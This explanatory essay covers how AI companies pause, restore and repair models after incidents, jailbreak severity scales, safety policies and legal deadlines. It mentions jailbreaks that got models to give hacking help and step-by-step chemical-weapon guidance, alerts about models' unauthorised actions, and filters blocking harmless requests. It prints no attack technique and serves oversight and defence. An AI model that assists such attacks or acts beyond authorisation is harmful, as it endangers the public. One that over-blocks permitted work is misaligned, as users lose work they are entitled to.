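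Academics who commented on GPT-6.1 mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but disliked that the company had made it itself. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University wanted enforceable limits set by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not have been the one to make it.

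### When is a complete stop better than a partial one?

Nearly every reason for switching a feature off applied in the Grok case. The harm was happening every hour, so xAI did not have to estimate a tiny probability, and each day of delay created more victims. xAI had no filter ready that could reliably tell a sexualised edit from a harmless one, as later tests confirmed. The women in the pictures had not chosen to use Grok, and unlike a customer who dislikes a chatbot's answers, they could not avoid the harm by leaving X, because someone else could still upload their photographs.

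A company should therefore weigh harm to the people in the pictures differently from inconvenience to users. Users who lose a feature for a week still benefit from it the rest of the time, and can reasonably accept some risk in exchange. If the company leaves the feature on while engineers look for a more precise filter, the people in the pictures, who got no benefit from it, have to put up with the harm for other people's convenience.

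The case for Google's pause was weaker on two of these points, since most people who saw a wrong picture had asked for it and few suffered lasting harm. Google was still right to stop, because it had no fix it trusted and users could easily do without the feature. In OpenAI's first pause, the research jobs could have harmed outsiders, who could not protect themselves by declining to buy OpenAI's products. But the jobs differed greatly in risk, so OpenAI could stop the dangerous ones first and deal with the others later.

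The most practical argument against stopping a feature completely is that people may depend on it. After a year, businesses may have built it into software that fails without it, and some people may rely on it for companionship, as OpenAI learned when it removed GPT-4o. The editing button on X was about a week old when xAI learned of the abuse, so almost nobody could have depended on it. A company that is going to stop a new feature therefore does less damage by stopping it early. With an older feature, the company can keep a limited version running, or give notice if the danger allows.

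Switching off a feature can prevent harm even if some users move to a less careful rival. In January 2026, other apps could also digitally undress people in photographs, and some of Grok's users no doubt knew of them. But Grok was free, was built into a network with hundreds of millions of users, and posted the pictures where the victim's friends would see them. If a third of the people who wanted such images had gone elsewhere, switching off the feature would still have prevented two thirds of the harm, and probably more, because a picture on an obscure website reaches fewer people.

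The argument over pausing training concerns competitors as well as users. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. That argument could hold for a long pause by the most careful company. It is much less convincing for a two-week pause, which would rarely change who leads, and it is no reason to continue work that is breaking into other people's systems. A careless company could use the same argument, since nearly every developer believes it is more responsible than some other developer.

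Restricting a model also hurts defenders. The suspension of Fable 5 also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to repair software. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. A company can reduce this harm by exempting defenders whose identity it has already checked, but this works badly if it only starts checking on the day of the emergency. Pausing the training of a future model hurts defenders less because they keep their current tools.

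### When can the company start again?

OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition depends on the company's own confidence, which outsiders cannot check. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last long enough for a company to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than for a fixed period. Her approach makes sense, but only if the company writes down the standard before the pressure to resume builds.

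A usable standard for Grok might have been that outside testers succeeded in sexualising a photograph of a real person in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts on X, in the app and on the website. xAI could then have restored the editing of cars and landscapes long before it solved the harder problem of photographs of people. The standard also needs a date for someone senior to review the stop, or a feature that few managers care about may stay off for months after it has become safe.

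The tests should include situations that the developer has not trained the model on. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying fault. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 on the tests it had failed until it passed them, its higher score would be weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. An outside group could keep some tests secret until the developer thinks the model is ready.

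Even good tests will miss some problems, so the company should restore the service in steps, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. Google and xAI both limited image tools to paying users, but Google was letting them try a repaired feature first, while xAI's was still broken. For a large system, OpenAI's approach of restoring service job by job is better, because a fault in one job need not stop the others. OpenAI told Condon's readers to expect more pauses as problems emerge. If it keeps the controls from the last pause ready, it should be able to start the next one within minutes.

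## What rules say how quickly a fix must come?

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume training, and AI companies have almost as much freedom over how quickly they fix a jailbreak. None of the main AI laws or company safety policies seems to set a fixed number of days for developers to do so. Some set deadlines for reporting harm, and others call only for prompt fixes. But for ordinary software, US government agencies will soon have as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

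### How severe is a jailbreak?

A deadline makes sense only if people can tell an urgent weakness from a trivial one. In early July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking and scores each on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
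|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
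| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation, the third, concerns skill at prompting a language model. A jailbreak that produces expert attack code, but only for someone who has spent weeks learning to prompt the model, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

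The sum of the four scores sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and attackers gain nothing from the model's output. A jailbreak that produced essentially the same output in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, would have received a more severe rating.

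This is a sensible way to decide whether a fix is worth the loss of capability or availability, but it means a rating can go out of date. A jailbreak may become less serious when another company releases an equally capable model, or suddenly more serious when someone posts a secret technique on a forum. The draft does not specify when a company should rescore a jailbreak.

Ending the scoring when a jailbreak gets a zero for capability gain is risky if the person who reported it tried it only on easy targets. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' technique would score about zero for capability gain, so nobody would score its breadth, even though the researchers had tried it only on simple flaws. Graders therefore need to try a technique on difficult targets before giving it a zero.

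Adding up the scores can also give two very different jailbreaks the same level. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first might expose a single unknown flaw in software that half the world's banks use, while the second gives beginners a little help with several minor attacks.

Anthropic deals with this by letting graders raise the calculated level but never lower it. They may raise it if one output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, if no fix will be available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. This stops managers from lowering an inconvenient total, but they can still choose low scores in the first place.

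### A scale without a timetable

The scale includes almost nothing about how quickly a company should respond. When Anthropic first outlined the scale on June 30, it promised that for the most severe jailbreaks it would "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". Its example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise applies only once Anthropic confirms the severity, so a week spent arguing over the level would not count as delay. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should shorten the time before confirmation. It gave no response times for the lower levels.

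The June dispute showed why an agreed timetable would help. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the government's order to Anthropic's failure to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access to the model. The order came only three days after the launch, and no rule set a deadline for Anthropic to act.

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic's announcement. They resemble Anthropic's, except that one, called depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. More importantly, CNAS would have government bodies do the grading. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the attack, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. The government would then choose a response, from a simple patch to cutting off public access. Officials have no product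 to protect, though they may have political reasons to be harder on some companies than others. CNAS sets no deadlines either and asks only for a "stronger, swifter response" to higher risks.

People in software security have seen severity scores misused before. For years, US agencies decided which software flaws to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates them from 0 to 10. But a flaw can be severe in theory and never attract an attacker, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that relying on these scores alone was no better than choosing flaws at random.

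Anthropic's scale avoids part of this problem because two of its axes concern how soon attackers could use a jailbreak. But it leaves out where the model is working. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The article also argues that a scale owned by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests handing the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. (Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own AI scoring project.)

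The industry has kept control so far. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the companies may be settling on one scale.

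### What the companies promise

Anthropic made the clearest company promise to fix jailbreaks. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to find and fix them "promptly enough" that its system would not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This was one of seven criteria for releasing models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic assessed its own rapid response to jailbreaks when it first applied those criteria in May 2025. Under a separate clause, if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards and they were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

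Tying speed to harm has an advantage over a fixed deadline, because the urgency of a fix depends on who knows the technique. The weakness is that Anthropic alone judged whether it had been prompt enough, and an outsider could hardly prove it had been too slow without knowing who had used the jailbreak.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic has since dropped that pledge, and Anthropic (2026) now describes the policy as a "voluntary framework". The edition in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. A reviewer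 could usefully criticise a slow fix afterwards, but such a review does not set a deadline for the fix.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. This requirement sets no deadline for fixing a safeguard that fails after release. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The same objection applies to the speed of fixes, because a company that hasn't defined "sufficiently" can't easily tell when a safeguard has become insufficient.

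In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's most precise timetable so far is its 30-minute rule for serious alerts about unauthorised actions by its own models. The rule does not cover jailbreaks that customers find.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in version 3.0, also ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities and provides for updating them after release, but sets no deadline in days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directed people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper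 and Gleave disagreed, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they got no acknowledgement and had no way to describe the jailbreak technique.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply, and a company's promise to fix problems quickly does little good if nobody there reads the reports.

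Other companies also leave out deadlines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, concluded that their frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Each gap makes it easier to delay a fix, because nobody can point to the moment when the company should have acted.

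### What AI laws require

The European Union comes closest to requiring a fix. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. If the risk from such a model becomes unacceptable, signatories must reduce it by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The code sets no specific deadline for doing so.

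EU rules are much more exact about when a company must report an incident than about when it must fix the cause. A company must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, so it could press for a quick fix in a particular case.

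California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets deadlines for reporting safety incidents but not for fixing particular weaknesses. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

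The duty to follow the framework turns a company's own promises into legal obligations. If a developer promised to block every universal jailbreak within 72 hours, California could penalise it for taking 80. A developer that promised only to act promptly would be much harder to punish, which gives companies a reason to keep new promises vague. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California and EU rules, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as their foundation. For OpenAI, the legal requirements therefore depend on a document that the company wrote and can change.

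Most reporting deadlines in both places start only after something has gone wrong. If a researcher finds a way to get weapon instructions from a model and tells only the company, that usually isn't an incident the company must report, so it could leave the jailbreak open for months without missing a reporting deadline.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. On December 3 the White House set deadlines for it, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these deadlines is for fixing a weakness, though the standards could include one. If they don't,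 an auditor may be able to confirm only that a company has a procedure for handling jailbreaks, regardless of how long it takes.

### Three days for software

The US government is much stricter about the software its agencies use. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced a directive that sets deadlines for fixes based on risk (CISA, 2026). One reason it gave was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines on December 7.

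The deadline depends first on whether attackers are known to be using the flaw. It then depends on whether the system is open to public networks, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the flaw gives them total control of the system or access to all its information. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations, which reduce to a short table.

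| How many of the three conditions apply | Known attacks | No known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| One | 14 days | 60 days, or the next major upgrade if the condition is total control |
| Two | 3 days | 14 days if the system is publicly exposed, otherwise 60 days |
| All three | 3 days | 3 days |

In most of the three-day cases with known attacks, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Verizon found that organisations typically took 43 days to patch a flaw fully, far longer than these deadlines allow. It is uncertain whether agencies will meet them. The previous directive also set deadlines but did not penalise agencies that missed them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

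FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services sold to the government, will revoke the certification of any service that is not following its matching rules after March 7, 2027. A company may not have to meet the deadline for fully repairing a flaw if it makes the flaw unreachable from the internet or stops attackers from automating the attack.

The same questions could be asked about a jailbreak. A public chatbot is always exposed, and attackers can often run a jailbreak from a script. If a universal jailbreak counts as total control, all three conditions apply, and the developer would have three days to fix it even if nobody had misused it. Anthropic took 19 days to bring Fable 5 back with a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, which would miss even a 14-day deadline for a full repair. But the company had made the model unreachable on the first day, and FedRAMP would probably accept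 that for an ordinary flaw.

A short deadline is easier to meet for software because the patch usually exists already and the agency only has to install it, whereas an AI developer has to invent the fix. With only three days, the developer would probably ship a crude filter that blocks many harmless requests. A rule that copied the software deadlines would therefore work better if it also copied FedRAMP's allowance for temporary measures. A developer could then restrict one feature within three days and take longer to build a precise classifier.

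Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and to send fuller details within 72 hours. From December 2027 they will also have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", which is no more exact than Anthropic's "promptly enough". Unlike the AI rules, the Act's reporting rule applies as soon as attackers use a flaw, even if nobody has yet shown serious harm. The Act covers products that people install or buy more clearly than it covers a chatbot that runs only on the developer's computers.

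### Who checks the grade?

Any deadline based on severity depends on an honest rating, and at present AI companies mostly rate the jailbreaks of their own models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even with FAR.AI's contacts, companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

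Companies have several reasons to choose a low rating. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record of a danger could also help someone who later sues. Deadlines would add another reason, because if a jailbreak rated "high" had to be fixed in three days and one rated "medium" in 30, a company could gain 27 days by taking one point off a borderline score.

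Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but want outsiders to be able to check how companies use it. Under their proposal, companies would publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and a researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics. Eventually a separate organisation would receive all reports, grade them and publish how long each company took to fix its models.

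An independent grader would also protect companies from exaggerated reports. Researchers who find jailbreaks may gain money and attention from a high rating, so they shouldn't decide the final rating either. Publishing the time taken for each fix seems especially useful, because people could then compare companies before anyone had agreed on a deadline. This would work only if companies measured the time from when the report arrived. Anthropic measures from when it confirms the severity, which would leave out the part of the delay that a company can most easily extend.

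Confidentiality agreements make such comparisons difficult. Anthropic's paid programme for jailbreaks involving weapons forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it is resolved. Its newer, unpaid programme for jailbreaks involving hacking in Fable 5 lets researchers warn other companies whose models have the same weakness, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Some secrecy about weapons is necessary, but a company could disclose how long it took to fix a jailbreak without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

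Even a well-enforced deadline would only guard against slow fixes, not overly broad ones. None of the rules described here caps the share of harmless requests that an AI company may block, or requires it to narrow a filter once a better one is possible. A developer that blocked every biology question for a year could comply with all of them. The US software directive is more balanced because it specifies which repairs agencies can delay. A CJS-0 rating could do the same for jailbreaks by giving companies an agreed reason to leave a harmless technique alone, but governments would also have to accept the rating.

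Outside testing may put some pressure on companies that block too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones, so a developer cannot get a good score by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. Customers can use the results to choose a model, but the index doesn't legally oblige a company that scores badly on harmless requests to change anything.
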